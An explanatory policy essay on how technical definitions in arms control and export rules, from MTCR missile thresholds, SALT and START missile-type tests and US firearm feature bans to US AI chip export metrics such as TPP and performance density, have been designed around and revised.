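Here ln is the natural logarithm. Both weights include the payload, so a lighter payload reduces the weight at burnout by a larger proportion than the weight at launch. This raises the ratio, and the missile goes faster. On a flat Earth without air, the greatest distance the missile can coast is its speed squared divided by the acceleration of gravity, so a 10% gain in speed adds 21% to the range.

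A hypothetical missile weighs 1,000 kg empty, carries 1,800 kg of propellant and expels its exhaust at 2,300 metres per second. Without air resistance or the pull of gravity during the burn, it would perform as follows.

| Payload | Weight at launch | Weight at burnout | Speed at burnout | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg | 3,800 kg | 2,000 kg | 1,476 m/s | 222 km |
| 500 kg | 3,300 kg | 1,500 kg | 1,813 m/s | 335 km |
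| 250 kg | 3,050 kg | 1,250 kg | 2,052 m/s | 429 km |

In theory, halving a missile's payload from 1,000 kg to 500 kg increases its range by half, with no change to the engine or the fuel. This is harder in practice, because a lighter nose moves the centre of gravity and a faster missile heats up more on its way down. Iraq roughly doubled the range of its Soviet Scud missiles in the 1980s by fitting lighter warheads and more fuel, and many of the modified missiles broke up in flight during the 1991 Gulf War. Even so, a rule about range has to specify a payload or a particular flight, or the missile's owner can choose the conditions under which range is measured.

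### RS-26 and Khorramshahr

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 left part of that choice to the missile's owner. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, so a missile could fall outside the ban if its range was either too long or too short. The treaty defined the range of a new type of ballistic missile as the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it. The other side could check this distance by tracking the test flights, but it could not require the missile to carry a normal load.

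In May 2012 Russia flew an RS-26 Rubezh missile about 5,800 km, from Plesetsk in the north-west to the Kamchatka peninsula, reportedly with a light payload. Several later tests covered only about 2,000 km, and Western analysts suspected that the missile's real targets were in Europe. Russian officials held that the RS-26 was an intercontinental missile, so it fell under New START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and complied with the INF treaty. They were right under the INF treaty's own range rule. The United States did formally accuse Russia of breaking the INF treaty, but over a cruise missile, the 9M729.

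One long flight took almost nothing away from Russia's capability against Europe. But each RS-26 that Russia deployed would have taken one of the 700 places that New START allowed for deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Russia did not deploy it. The state news agency TASS reported in 2018 that the government had dropped it from its armament programme because it could not pay for both the RS-26 and the Avangard glide vehicle. The design evidently suited the ranges that the INF treaty had banned until it ended in August 2019. In November 2024 Russia struck the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a missile called Oreshnik, which President Vladimir Putin described as intermediate-range and the Pentagon said was based on the RS-26.

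Iran's Khorramshahr missile raises the same problem without a treaty. Iranian leaders have long described 2,000 km as a self-imposed limit on missile range. When Iran presented the latest version in 2023, it gave the range as 2,000 km with an unusually heavy warhead of about 1,500 kg. Outside estimates put the range at around 3,000 km with a much lighter warhead. Israel and the American bases around the Gulf are within 2,000 km of Iran, so the limit barely restricts Iran against the targets it cares most about. It does mean Iran has forgone openly testing a missile that could reach much of Europe. Anyone relying on the limit has to monitor warhead weight as well as the distances flown.

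### The 300 km and 500 kg line

The Missile Technology Control Regime deals with this trade-off explicitly. Seven governments set up the regime in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and later widened it to cover chemical and biological weapons. It now has 35 partners, and MTCR (2017) describes it as informal and voluntary, with each government making its own licensing decisions. The strictest controls cover Category I, which includes complete rockets and drones capable of carrying 500 kg or more for 300 km or more. Governments are supposed to apply "a strong presumption to deny" such exports and to approve them only on rare occasions.

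The words "capable of" mean that a missile is classified by what it can do, whatever range and payload its manufacturer advertises. A manufacturer could advertise the missile in the table as carrying 1,000 kg to 222 km, but it would still be in Category I because it can also carry 500 kg to 335 km. MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) requires governments to consider the ability to trade range against payload when they review an export. It also defines payload broadly. For a cruise missile, payload includes the fuzes and any removable supports for the warhead, so the manufacturer cannot count only the explosive.

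Category I still requires a missile to meet both a payload and a range threshold, so one that can carry only 450 kg to 300 km falls outside it. That missile falls into Category II, which covers any complete rocket or drone with a range of at least 300 km, whatever the payload. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020) notes that governments have more discretion over these exports than over Category I exports. To avoid both categories, a seller has to reduce the range below 300 km.

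Sellers have kept missile ranges just below the 300 km limit. Russia offers the Iskander-E for export with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg, while its own forces use the Iskander-M, which reaches up to 500 km. India and Russia gave the early BrahMos cruise missile a range of 290 km. Its warhead of 200 to 300 kg already kept it out of Category I, so staying below 300 km mattered only for Category II.

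Defenders of the regime can fairly say that these limits worked. The Iskander pair is the best evidence, because the same manufacturer builds both versions and the domestic one shows what it can do. The export version has 56% of the domestic version's range, so from a fixed position it covers less than a third of the area. It cannot hit targets in the last 220 km of the domestic version's range, whereas the A800 chip kept most of its usefulness for small jobs. The shorter range made the missile less capable, so much of this was real compliance.

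That defence has limits. By the arithmetic above, halving the warhead's weight would add roughly a quarter to the range, taking a 280 km missile to about 350 km. The restraint can also be temporary. India joined the regime in June 2016, and in March 2017 it tested a BrahMos with a range of more than 400 km. Such a quick change suggests that the original missile had unused range. The threshold also doesn't address the threat from missiles with a range of 280 km, which is far enough to matter between many neighbouring states. For that case, the guidelines apply the same presumption of denial to any missile, listed or not, if a government judges that the buyer intends it for weapons of mass destruction.

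### Measuring a cruise missile

Exporters of cruise missiles could also choose which flight altitude to assume when stating range. Jet engines use more fuel per kilometre in the dense air near the ground, so a missile that flies low to avoid radar has a shorter range than the same missile flying high. In the late 1990s, Britain and France agreed to sell the United Arab Emirates the Black Shaheen, an export version of their Storm Shadow missile. The US government objected that the missile belonged in Category I, while the sellers maintained that the export complied with the guidelines. Both sides could defend their figures as long as the regime had no common way of measuring range.

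The partners agreed on a definition of range in 2002. Under the current text, a government must assume full tanks, a one-way flight, still air and the most fuel-efficient speed and altitude. It must also ignore operational restrictions and the reach of data links. A drone whose radio works only to 150 km therefore counts as having the full range its fuel allows. For ballistic missiles, the government must assume the trajectory that gives the greatest range.

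The new rule stopped sellers from measuring range at low altitude in later sales, but the Emirates still received the Black Shaheen. It is hard to tell how much range the export version lost, because the manufacturer says only that Storm Shadow's range exceeds 250 km, and outside estimates run to about twice that. If the dispute was mainly about the flight profile, the buyer may have lost very little range.

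### Drones that stopped counting as missiles

The regime exempts aircraft with a pilot on board. A fighter can carry several tonnes of bombs well over 300 km without coming under the rules, while a large surveillance drone falls into Category I. The United States, which makes many such drones, has tried for years to change this. In 2018 the United States proposed moving some drones below a certain maximum speed to Category II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). The partners, who decide by consensus, did not adopt the proposal.

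In July 2020, the Trump administration acted alone and announced that it would treat "a carefully selected subset" of Category I drones as Category II if they could not exceed 800 km per hour. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* names the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk among the drones affected. In effect, the US government added high speed as a third condition for Category I, and a drone now had to meet all three. Manufacturers did not have to change anything, so the drones lost no capability. No designer evaded the threshold, and the change is also hard to call cheating because the regime is voluntary and leaves each decision to the exporting government.

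The Biden administration kept the policy. In September 2025 the State Department went further and began reviewing requests for drones case by case, much as it reviews requests for fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that the change would open the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones.

New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* defends the earlier step by arguing that many drones meet the technical definition without posing the nuclear threat that the regime was meant to prevent. This objection to the definition as a poor proxy is reasonable for slow drones that air defences can easily shoot down. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* goes much further, arguing that spreading American missiles and drones to selected countries is part of the solution and that the presumption of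 denial needs radical reform. Competition is also part of the argument, as the Congressional Research Service cites press and expert reports that China and the United Arab Emirates, neither of which is an MTCR partner, have exported Category I drones.

The main objection to relaxing the rules for drones is the precedent it could set. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that it could legitimise relaxing them for ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads. Two RAND reports cited by the Congressional Research Service played down the risk that a buyer would turn a drone into a cruise missile, so that risk looks smaller.

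In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's interim rule, *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), also eased controls on some smaller civil drones. A final rule took effect on 13 August. *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, reports that the final rule raised the endurance threshold from 30 minutes to 3 hours and stopped counting a drone's tolerance of wind gusts. Drones with less than 3 hours of endurance and a range under 300 km can now be exported to most countries without a licence.

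The rule keeps the missile controls that apply at a range of 300 km, and at 300 km with a 500 kg payload. It also keeps stricter controls on short-endurance drones that carry certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation equipment. Officials explained that a buyer could otherwise get sensitive equipment by removing it from a cheap drone.

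## Weapons definitions with several technical features

Rule-makers can also define a weapon by a list of features, so that a design may still be covered after one number is changed. American and Soviet negotiators did this for nuclear missiles in the 1970s, and later rule-makers did the same for Iraqi missiles, cluster munitions and rifles. Some lists worked much better than others, depending mainly on how much capability a designer lost by dropping the listed features and whether anyone else could measure those features.

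### When a modified missile becomes a new one

The SALT II treaty (1979) between the United States and the Soviet Union capped the number of long-range nuclear weapons on each side. It also allowed each side only one new type of intercontinental ballistic missile, a limit meant to slow the weapons' improvement. Both sides could keep modernising their existing missiles, so the negotiators had to decide how much a missile could change before it counted as new.

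The definition compared a missile with those that had flown by 1 May 1979 on six characteristics. A missile was new if it had a different number of stages, if any stage switched between liquid and solid propellant, or if its length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5%. Throw-weight is the weight of the warheads, the device that aims and releases them, and any decoys. The definition was disjunctive, meaning that one difference was enough, so a designer who wanted a missile to count as an old one had to match the old one on all six characteristics.

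The treaty also blocked some ways of exploiting the list. If a government reduced a missile's throw-weight by more than 5% by loading fewer warheads, the missile still counted as the old type. If an existing type carried one warhead and a device for aiming it, the warhead had to make up at least half of the throw-weight. Otherwise a government could have tested a missile with one small warhead and later used the spare capacity to carry more warheads.

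The list left out accuracy, which largely determines whether a missile can destroy an enemy missile in its silo. Christman, in *The Selling of SALT* (1979), explains that the need for verification appeared to limit the restrictions to size, weight, stages and fuel. American satellites and listening posts could not monitor a missile's gyroscopes or on-board computers. The Soviet Union could therefore put better guidance into an existing missile without it counting as a new type. By the late 1970s it was deploying versions accurate enough to threaten many American missiles in their silos. Ralph Earle, who led the US delegation at the end of the talks, later called the restriction on new types only "a gesture" towards limiting quality, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986).

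### The SS-25 and the missing baseline

In 1982 the Soviet Union began testing a missile that Western governments called the SS-24, and declared it as its one new type. Early the next year it began testing the SS-25, which had a single warhead and travelled on a truck. Soviet officials described the SS-25 as a modernised SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. The SS-25 and SS-13 both had three solid-fuel stages, and their Soviet designations, RS-12M and RS-12, marked the newer missile as a modification of the older one. The Reagan administration replied that the SS-25 had 50% more throw-weight than the SS-13 and was therefore a second new type.

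A percentage limit depends on an accurate baseline, and here the baseline was the throw-weight of the SS-13, an old missile whose specifications Moscow would not disclose. The United States calculated its figures by watching test flights and intercepting telemetry, the data a missile radios to the ground. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, said the Americans had put the SS-13's throw-weight too low and the SS-25's too high. If the SS-13's throw-weight were 20% higher than the American figure and the SS-25's 20% lower, the two would be equal.

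Outsiders therefore could not be sure whether the Soviet Union was evading the treaty or cheating. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) concluded that Moscow was "obviously trying to exploit treaty loopholes and ambiguities", but that the United States could prove few, if any, of the violations it alleged.

The two governments then argued about verification. SALT II banned the encoding of telemetry only when it impeded verification, and US officials conceded to the Washington Post that whether it did was a judgment call. They said the encoding was heaviest on the SS-25. *SALT Shakers*, an article from the time, points out that a more specific limit would have required the United States to reveal what it could intercept. Perry (1977) had already warned in *The Faces of Verification* that such monitoring could generally confirm limits on the number of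 weapons but was less dependable for changes in their quality.

The US Senate never ratified SALT II, although both governments said they would observe it. In 1986 President Reagan cited Soviet violations when he announced that the United States would exceed the treaty's numerical limits. According to his defence secretary, the Soviet Union had deployed 72 SS-25s by then.

### How START I changed the test

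The two governments signed a new treaty, START I, in July 1991. Under the revised test in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Definitions Annex*, a missile was new if it differed from every earlier type in at least one of the listed ways.

| Characteristic | Change that made a missile new under SALT II | Change that made a missile new under START I |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | any | any |
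| Type of propellant in any stage | any | any |
| Launch weight | more than 5% | 10% or more |
| Length | more than 5% | 10% or more, for the first stage or for the missile without its front section |
| Diameter | more than 5% | 5% or more, for the first stage |
| Throw-weight | more than 5% | an increase of 21% or more, with a change of 5% or more in the length of the first stage |

The last row was a compromise. According to an interview in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, the Soviets had refused to let throw-weight count at all, though it was the best measure of a missile's potential. In the final list, meeting any one criterion made a missile new, but the throw-weight criterion required two changes. A missile with 50% more throw-weight did not count as new on that ground unless the length of its first stage had also changed, which an inspector could see and measure.

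START I's percentages were looser than SALT II's because classifying a missile as "new" had different consequences under each treaty. Under SALT II, a government wanted an improved missile to count as old, because it could have only one new type. START I assigned each type of missile a number of warheads and banned flight tests with more than that number. A new type would get its own number, so a government now had a reason to claim that an old missile was new. The negotiators therefore required changes large enough that no missile could qualify as new without substantial engineering and flight testing. They also required a government relying on throw-weight to measure both changes against the same earlier missile, so it could not pick a convenient baseline for each.

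Russia later had this incentive. In 2007 it tested the RS-24 with several warheads, while START I allowed only one on the closely related Topol-M. Russia presented the RS-24 as a new missile, but critics in Washington regarded it as a Topol-M with more warheads.

START I did more to fix the baseline than to refine the list. Each side handed over technical data on its missiles before signing, and the treaty provided for exhibitions at which the other side could measure them. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, a US government commentary on the data exchange, says that either side could still challenge most of these figures, but not the throw-weights of existing missiles, because both governments had agreed on them. The agreed throw-weights were 600 kg for the SS-13 and 1,000 kg for the SS-25, which is 67% more. START I measured throw-weight by its own rules,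 so these figures do not strictly settle the earlier dispute, but they make the Soviet position hard to believe.

The treaty also dealt with the trade-off between range and payload. Under the U.S. State Department's *Throw-Weight Protocol*, a government with a new land-based missile had to demonstrate at least the greatest throw-weight that the missile could deliver to 11,000 km. It could no longer fly the missile with a light load and declare that load as the throw-weight.

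### The Al-Samoud 2

UN inspectors in Iraq had much better access to the missiles they were judging. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council banned Iraq from having ballistic missiles with a range above 150 km. Iraq could still build shorter-range missiles, and its engineers could learn from them how to build larger ones. In 1994 the head of the inspectors directed Iraq by letter to keep the diameter of its missiles below 600 mm. Another letter in 1997 prohibited Iraq from using the engines of certain anti-aircraft missiles in ballistic missiles.

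Diameter is a proxy for range, because a wider body holds more propellant. An inspector can measure diameter with a tape before the missile has flown, whereas range depends on what the missile carries and how it flies. The two limits formed a disjunctive rule, since Iraq was not supposed to exceed either one.

The first Al-Samoud missile was 500 mm wide. Iraq developed the Al-Samoud 2 while the inspectors were out of the country between 1998 and 2002. It was 760 mm wide, which gives 2.3 times the volume for the same length, and it used an anti-aircraft missile's engine. In January 2003 Hans Blix, who then led the inspectors, told the Security Council that the Al-Samoud 2 had flown up to 183 km in tests.

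Iraq had declared the tests itself, so this was not a hidden breach. Iraqi officials argued that the test missiles were lighter because they lacked their full guidance equipment, and that a complete missile would stay within 150 km. Blix convened a panel of outside experts rather than rely on the test flights or the diameter alone. The panel worked from the design data that Iraq had supplied and concluded unanimously that both declared versions could exceed 150 km. Iraq began destroying the missiles on 1 March and had destroyed about 70 when the inspectors left, shortly before the American-led invasion.

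The missile exceeded the diameter limit, so inspectors could suspect it on sight. The ground for destroying it was the range limit in the Security Council's resolution. Iraq could not win the argument by disputing the payload, because the inspectors could examine the engines, tanks and factories.

### Five conditions for a cluster munition

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over an area. Many fail to explode and later kill civilians. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which governments adopted in 2008, bans weapons that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kg each. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition only if it meets all of these conditions:

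- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg.
- Each submunition can detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it if it fails to explode as intended.
- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

The exemption requires all five features, so a weapon that lacks any one of them is banned, and a manufacturer cannot avoid the ban just by adding a self-destruct device to an old design. The German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS both qualify for the exemption. Each is an artillery shell that releases two submunitions, which descend over the battlefield and use sensors to search for an armoured vehicle. The American CBU-105 bomb also has sensors and self-destruct devices, but it scatters 40 small warheads, which is too many to qualify.

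Some governments wanted to exempt any weapon if less than about 1% of its submunitions failed to explode. The failure rate is more closely related to the harm than the number of submunitions, but it depends on test conditions. Israel's M85 submunition, which has a self-destruct device, did well in trials, but after the 2006 war in Lebanon, surveyors found that roughly a tenth of those fired had not exploded. An inspector can count and weigh submunitions without trusting the manufacturer's trials.

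Meeting these conditions means giving up most of what a cluster munition is for. A shell with two guided submunitions can attack two vehicles, but it cannot cover a field with explosions. An army that wants to attack an area can still use a weapon with no submunitions. The United States has not joined the convention, but under its own policy it replaced one rocket's 404 submunitions with a single warhead that throws out about 180,000 tungsten fragments. The replacement is still deadly over a wide area, but it leaves no submunitions behind, so it addresses the convention's concern with unexploded submunitions rather than evading it.

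### Imported rifles and the feature that mattered

American rules on rifles also used lists of features, but manufacturers could easily drop most of them. Federal law allows a company to import a firearm if it is particularly suitable for, or readily adaptable to, sporting purposes. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) applies this test. In 1989, a gunman killed five children at a California school with a semi-automatic copy of an AK-47, which reloads itself and fires one shot for each pull of the trigger. After the shooting, the agency looked that year for features that distinguished military rifles from sporting ones.

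It identified eight features: the ability to take a detachable magazine, a folding or telescoping stock, a separate pistol grip, the ability to take a bayonet, a flash suppressor, a bipod, a grenade launcher and night sights. Any one of these except the ability to take a detachable magazine was enough to bar a semi-automatic rifle from import.

Manufacturers removed the other seven features. For example, they could replace a separate pistol grip with a stock that had a hole for the thumb. In a 1998 review, ATF and the Treasury counted at least 59 models that companies had rebuilt this way, 39 of them based on the AK-47. Nearly all could still take the large magazines made for the original military rifles. When the government suspended imports for the review, companies held permits to import almost 600,000 of these rifles and had applied to import another million.

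The 1989 test was disjunctive, so a rifle had to lose all seven features to evade it. Even removing all seven sacrifices little if each contributes little to what the rifle does. The difficulty of evading such a rule depends on how much the listed features matter to the capability, and a long list of minor features can protect less than a single feature on which the capability depends.

The 1998 review reached nearly the same conclusion. It kept the seven features and added another, the ability to take a large-capacity magazine designed for a military assault weapon. Officials saw no sporting use for this ability and cited Congress's finding that such magazines let a shooter fire many rounds without reloading. Only one of the rebuilt models, a version of the VEPR rifle, appeared to lack the added feature. A manufacturer could still make the others importable, but only by giving up the firepower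 of the large magazines.

Importers found another way around the import test, though it took more work. They brought in AK-type rifles that accepted only a narrow ten-round magazine, and American companies widened the magazine opening and added the missing features. Federal rules allow this if the finished rifle contains no more than ten imported parts from a list of 20. The import test was based on the right feature, but it could not restrict changes made after a rifle arrived.

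Handguns have a different import test, a weighted index introduced after the Gun Control Act of 1968. Importers score each pistol for features such as length, weight, calibre and safety devices, and a pistol needs 75 points to qualify. An adjustable target sight earns up to 10. When Glock began exporting pistols to the United States in the 1980s, it fitted adjustable sights to reach the score, and dealers could swap them for ordinary ones after import. This matches the theory of such indexes, which predicts that companies will gain points in the least expensive way.

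### The 1994 ban and its compliant copies

Congress went beyond imports in September 1994 and banned the manufacture and sale of new "semiautomatic assault weapons" for ten years. The ban named some models and defined others by their features. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban*, it covered semi-automatic rifles that could take a detachable magazine and had at least two of five features: a folding or telescoping stock, a protruding pistol grip, a bayonet mount, a flash suppressor or a barrel threaded for one, and a grenade launcher.

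The 1994 ban was easier to evade than the 1989 import test, because a manufacturer could keep any one of the five listed features. Makers of AR-15 rifles usually kept the pistol grip and left off the bayonet mount and the flash suppressor. The law also banned copies of the models it named, but only exact copies. *Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban* (Roth and Koper, 1999) reports that shortening the barrel by a few millimetres was enough to make a banned gun legal.

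Prices are a rough sign that buyers lost little. In the year before the ban, prices of AR-15s and similar rifles at least doubled because dealers expected the existing guns to become collectors' items. After the ban took effect, prices fell nearly to their 1992 level and stayed there until at least mid-1996. Roth and Koper attribute the fall to legal substitutes and to a surge in production before the deadline, when output of five groups of assault weapons and their substitutes more than doubled. If buyers had valued the banned features highly, the older rifles should have kept more of their premium, although the surge makes this hard to judge.

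Supporters of the ban called the redesigned rifles a loophole because they fired the same ammunition at the same rate and accepted the same magazines. Manufacturers and many gun owners considered the rifles lawful, since Congress had listed the features it objected to and the companies had stopped selling rifles with the prohibited combination. Each side's argument about the features partly undercut its own position. Supporters held that pistol grips and similar features made a rifle easier to control in rapid fire. If so, a rifle without them was somewhat less dangerous, and its maker had partly complied. Opponents described the features as largely cosmetic, which suggests that the ban achieved little but also that obeying it took little away from shooters.

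In the official evaluation, *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban*, Koper, Woods and Roth (2004) leaned towards the view that the features mattered little. They write that most of them "have little to do with the weapons' operation" and that removing them was enough to make a gun legal. In the six cities they studied, the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell by 17% to 72%, and the decline came mainly from pistols. They found no clear decline for rifles, partly because crimes with these rifles were rare and partly because criminals could use very similar models made after the ban.

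Congress had also banned new magazines holding more than ten rounds. Koper and colleagues call a large magazine arguably the most important working feature of most assault weapons. Before the ban, guns with such magazines made up 14% to 26% of guns used in crime, while assault weapons made up about 2% in most studies. The magazine limit therefore targeted a feature found on far more of the guns used in crime, but criminal use of large magazines held steady or rose through at least the late 1990s in the four places with data. The researchers mainly blame an exemption for magazines made before the ban. About 25 million were already in the country, and importers brought in another 4.7 million by 2000.

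A good choice of metric is therefore not enough to make a limit on the essential feature effective. Koper and colleagues expected a renewed ban to have small effects at best, partly because it was unclear how often the outcome of an attack depended on firing more than ten shots without reloading. In one city, 3% of handgun fire incidents involved more than ten shots, and these incidents produced almost 5% of the gunshot victims. The researchers still thought that if criminals actually used large magazines less, this could have a non-trivial effect on the number of people shot.

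A loosely worded definition can also let manufacturers keep the feature it was meant to restrict. California applied its own features test to rifles with detachable magazines, and treated a magazine as fixed if removing it required a tool. Manufacturers responded with the "bullet button", a recessed catch that a shooter could press with the tip of a cartridge. Shooters could reload almost as quickly as before, and the rifle could keep its pistol grip and folding stock. California changed the definition in 2016, and a magazine now counts as fixed only if the shooter must partly dismantle the gun to remove it.

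### Pistol braces and rules without fixed numbers

Since the 1930s, federal law has required owners to register rifles with barrels shorter than 16 inches, because they are powerful and easy to hide. The law defines a rifle partly by intent, as a weapon its maker designed and intended to be fired from the shoulder. The registration requirement does not cover pistols with short barrels. In 2012 an inventor devised a brace that straps a heavy pistol to the forearm, to help a disabled veteran shoot with one hand. Many owners found they could also press the brace against a shoulder, which gave them something close to an unregistered short rifle. ATF estimated that Americans owned at least 3 million braces.

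In 2021 the agency proposed a scoring sheet that would have given points for features of the weapon and its brace. Four points in either of two sections would have classified the weapon as a rifle. A designer could have used the sheet to find the easiest way to keep both sections below four points.

The final rule of January 2023 replaced the points with a test of whether the brace gave enough surface to fire from the shoulder, followed by six other factors: the weapon's weight or length, the distance from the trigger to the back of the brace, the type of sights, whether the weapon needed the rear part to work, how the maker advertised the weapon, and how people were likely to use it. The last two were meant to address weapons sold for one purpose and used for another. The rule set no number for any factor and did not specify how many had to indicate a rifle.

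That made the rule difficult both to design around and to obey. In August 2023 a federal appeals court in New Orleans found that the agency had probably acted unlawfully, because it had asked for public comment on a scoring sheet and then issued a quite different rule. A district judge in Texas set the rule aside nationwide in June 2024 for that reason and because he found it arbitrary. Two months later another appeals court, in St. Louis, objected that the agency had compared weapons with rifles by weight and length without saying what weight or length was too much. It also objected that a maker's legal position could depend on what other people said about its product. The government dropped its appeal in the Texas case in 2025.

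The courts did not rule out definitions that combine several factors. ATF's broad discretion over imports had survived earlier challenges, but a company applying to import a weapon risks a refused application. An owner who misjudged a braced pistol risked prosecution for having an unregistered rifle, and so needed to be able to work out beforehand how the weapon would be classified.

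## US export limits on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

American export rules define a restricted AI chip almost entirely by numbers, so an exporter can classify one from its data sheet. This gives companies the certainty that owners of braced pistols lacked, but it also lets designers see exactly how far they need to reduce a chip's specifications. Nvidia twice had a version for China ready within about a month of a new rule. Officials took 11 months to restrict the A800 and 17 months to restrict its successor, the H20, changing the metrics each time.

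| Date | Step | Metrics and limits | Chips affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Rule | Link speed of 600 GB/s or more, and a processing score of 4,800 or more | A100, H100 |
| November 2022 to March 2023 | Redesign | Link speed cut to 400 GB/s | A800, H800 |
| October 2023 | Rule | TPP of 4,800 or more, or a lower TPP with high performance density | A800, H800 |
| November 2023 | Redesign | TPP of 2,368, performance density of 2.9 | H20 |
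| April 2025 | Letter to Nvidia | Memory bandwidth or link speed equal to the H20's | H20 |
| January 2026 | Rule | Easier licensing if TPP is below 21,000 and memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s | H200, MI325X |

### What the metrics measure

Total processing performance, or TPP, measures how fast a chip can do arithmetic. AI models mostly repeat one small step, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts this step as two operations, which gives the formula:

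TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length of the numbers multiplied

The H20 can perform 74 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP (2 × 148 × 8). Multiplying by bit length therefore stops a manufacturer from changing the score by quoting the chip's speed at a different bit length. If the lengths give different scores, the highest one counts. The rule ignores the much higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for data in which many of the numbers are zero. The H100, which succeeded the A100 as Nvidia's leading chip, has a TPP of about 15,800.

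Link speed matters most in training, when thousands of chips work on one model and constantly swap partial results. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads and writes its own working memory. The 2022 rule did not restrict memory bandwidth, because it counted traffic over all of a chip's inputs and outputs except traffic to "volatile memories", the kind these chips use.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Only processing silicon with modern three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area, so a manufacturer cannot lower the figure by adding memory or silicon with older types of transistor. The A100 has an area of 826 mm² and a TPP of 4,992, for a density of 6.0. The H100 is slightly smaller and more than three times as fast, so its density is about 19.

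### What the slower links cost

The October 2022 rule restricted only chips that met thresholds for both processing speed and link speed. Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for China that appeared in March 2023, kept the H100's processing speed but had a slower link. Nellis and Lee of Reuters quote a source in the Chinese chip industry who put the H800's link speed at about half the H100's. The published figures are 400 GB/s for the H800 and 900 GB/s for the H100.

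Both Chinese versions were well below the 600 GB/s limit. HotHardware wondered whether Nvidia had left a gap so it could sell a 500 GB/s version the following year. A more mundane explanation is that the limit applied to the combined bandwidth of all a chip's connections, including the one to the server's main processor, so the A800 was closer to the limit than the 200 GB/s gap suggests.

The slowdown depended on how much of a job was spent waiting for data. Suppose a group of H100s spends 8% of its time moving data over these links and cannot compute meanwhile. On H800s, moving the data takes 2.25 times as long, so the whole job takes 10% longer. If the share is 24%, the job takes 30% longer. Reuters reported in May 2023 that some AI tasks took 10% to 30% longer on the H800. A buyer could add chips to make up for the slowdown or wait a few more weeks.

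Good engineering could reduce the loss further. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that rivalled the leading American ones of the time. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or eight weeks. Its engineers arranged the work so that chips computed while data was in transit, and they reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. The slow links therefore still took up at most roughly 20 units per chip, because a cluster of H100s also uses some capacity to move data.

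A report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cites DeepSeek's models as evidence that the United States restricted the H800 too late. It also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips, never money. So the rules did slow the company down, though the evidence suggests they did so more by limiting how many chips it could buy than by slowing the links between them.

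### Counting silicon as well as speed

The Bureau of Industry and Security revised the rule in October 2023, saying it had learned of additional chips that offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones. It dropped link speed as a criterion, so any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, including the A800 and the H800.

Buyers could have evaded a limit on TPP alone by replacing one large chip with many small ones. If an A100 were split into two equal chips, each would have a TPP of 2,496, far below the 4,800 threshold, but together they would have the original's processing power. Each would also have half the area, so its performance density would still be 6.0. Officials added performance density as a metric to prevent this substitution.

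The new definition had an upper tier, for which an exporter needed a licence, and a lower tier, for which it had to notify the government and wait 25 days for any objection. A chip was in the upper tier if it had:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

A chip outside the upper tier was in the lower tier if it had:

- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of 1.6 or more, or
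- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 3.2 or more.

For a data-centre chip going to China, the two tiers worked out as follows.

| TPP | Density below 1.6 | Density 1.6 to under 3.2 | Density 3.2 to under 5.92 | Density 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | free | free | free | free |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | free | free | notify | licence |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | free | notify | notify | licence |
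| 4,800 or more | licence | licence | licence | licence |

The figure of 5.92 is the density of an 811 mm² chip with a TPP of 4,800. The A100 and H100 are both about that size, so officials presumably derived the figure from chips like these.

The two half-size A100s would need a licence under this table, and so would three chips a third of the size. Four quarter-size chips, with a TPP of 1,248 each, would not need one, but the buyer would have to pay for four sets of packaging, memory and links. An H100 would have to be split into ten chips to avoid the licence requirement. The density rule still allowed splitting but set a minimum number of pieces, which rises as the original chip gets faster.

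A designer can also lower the density by using more silicon for the same speed. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 was exempt from the limits if it had more than 3,000 mm² of silicon, nearly four times as much as an H100. The extra silicon is expensive because manufacturing capacity for advanced chips is scarce.

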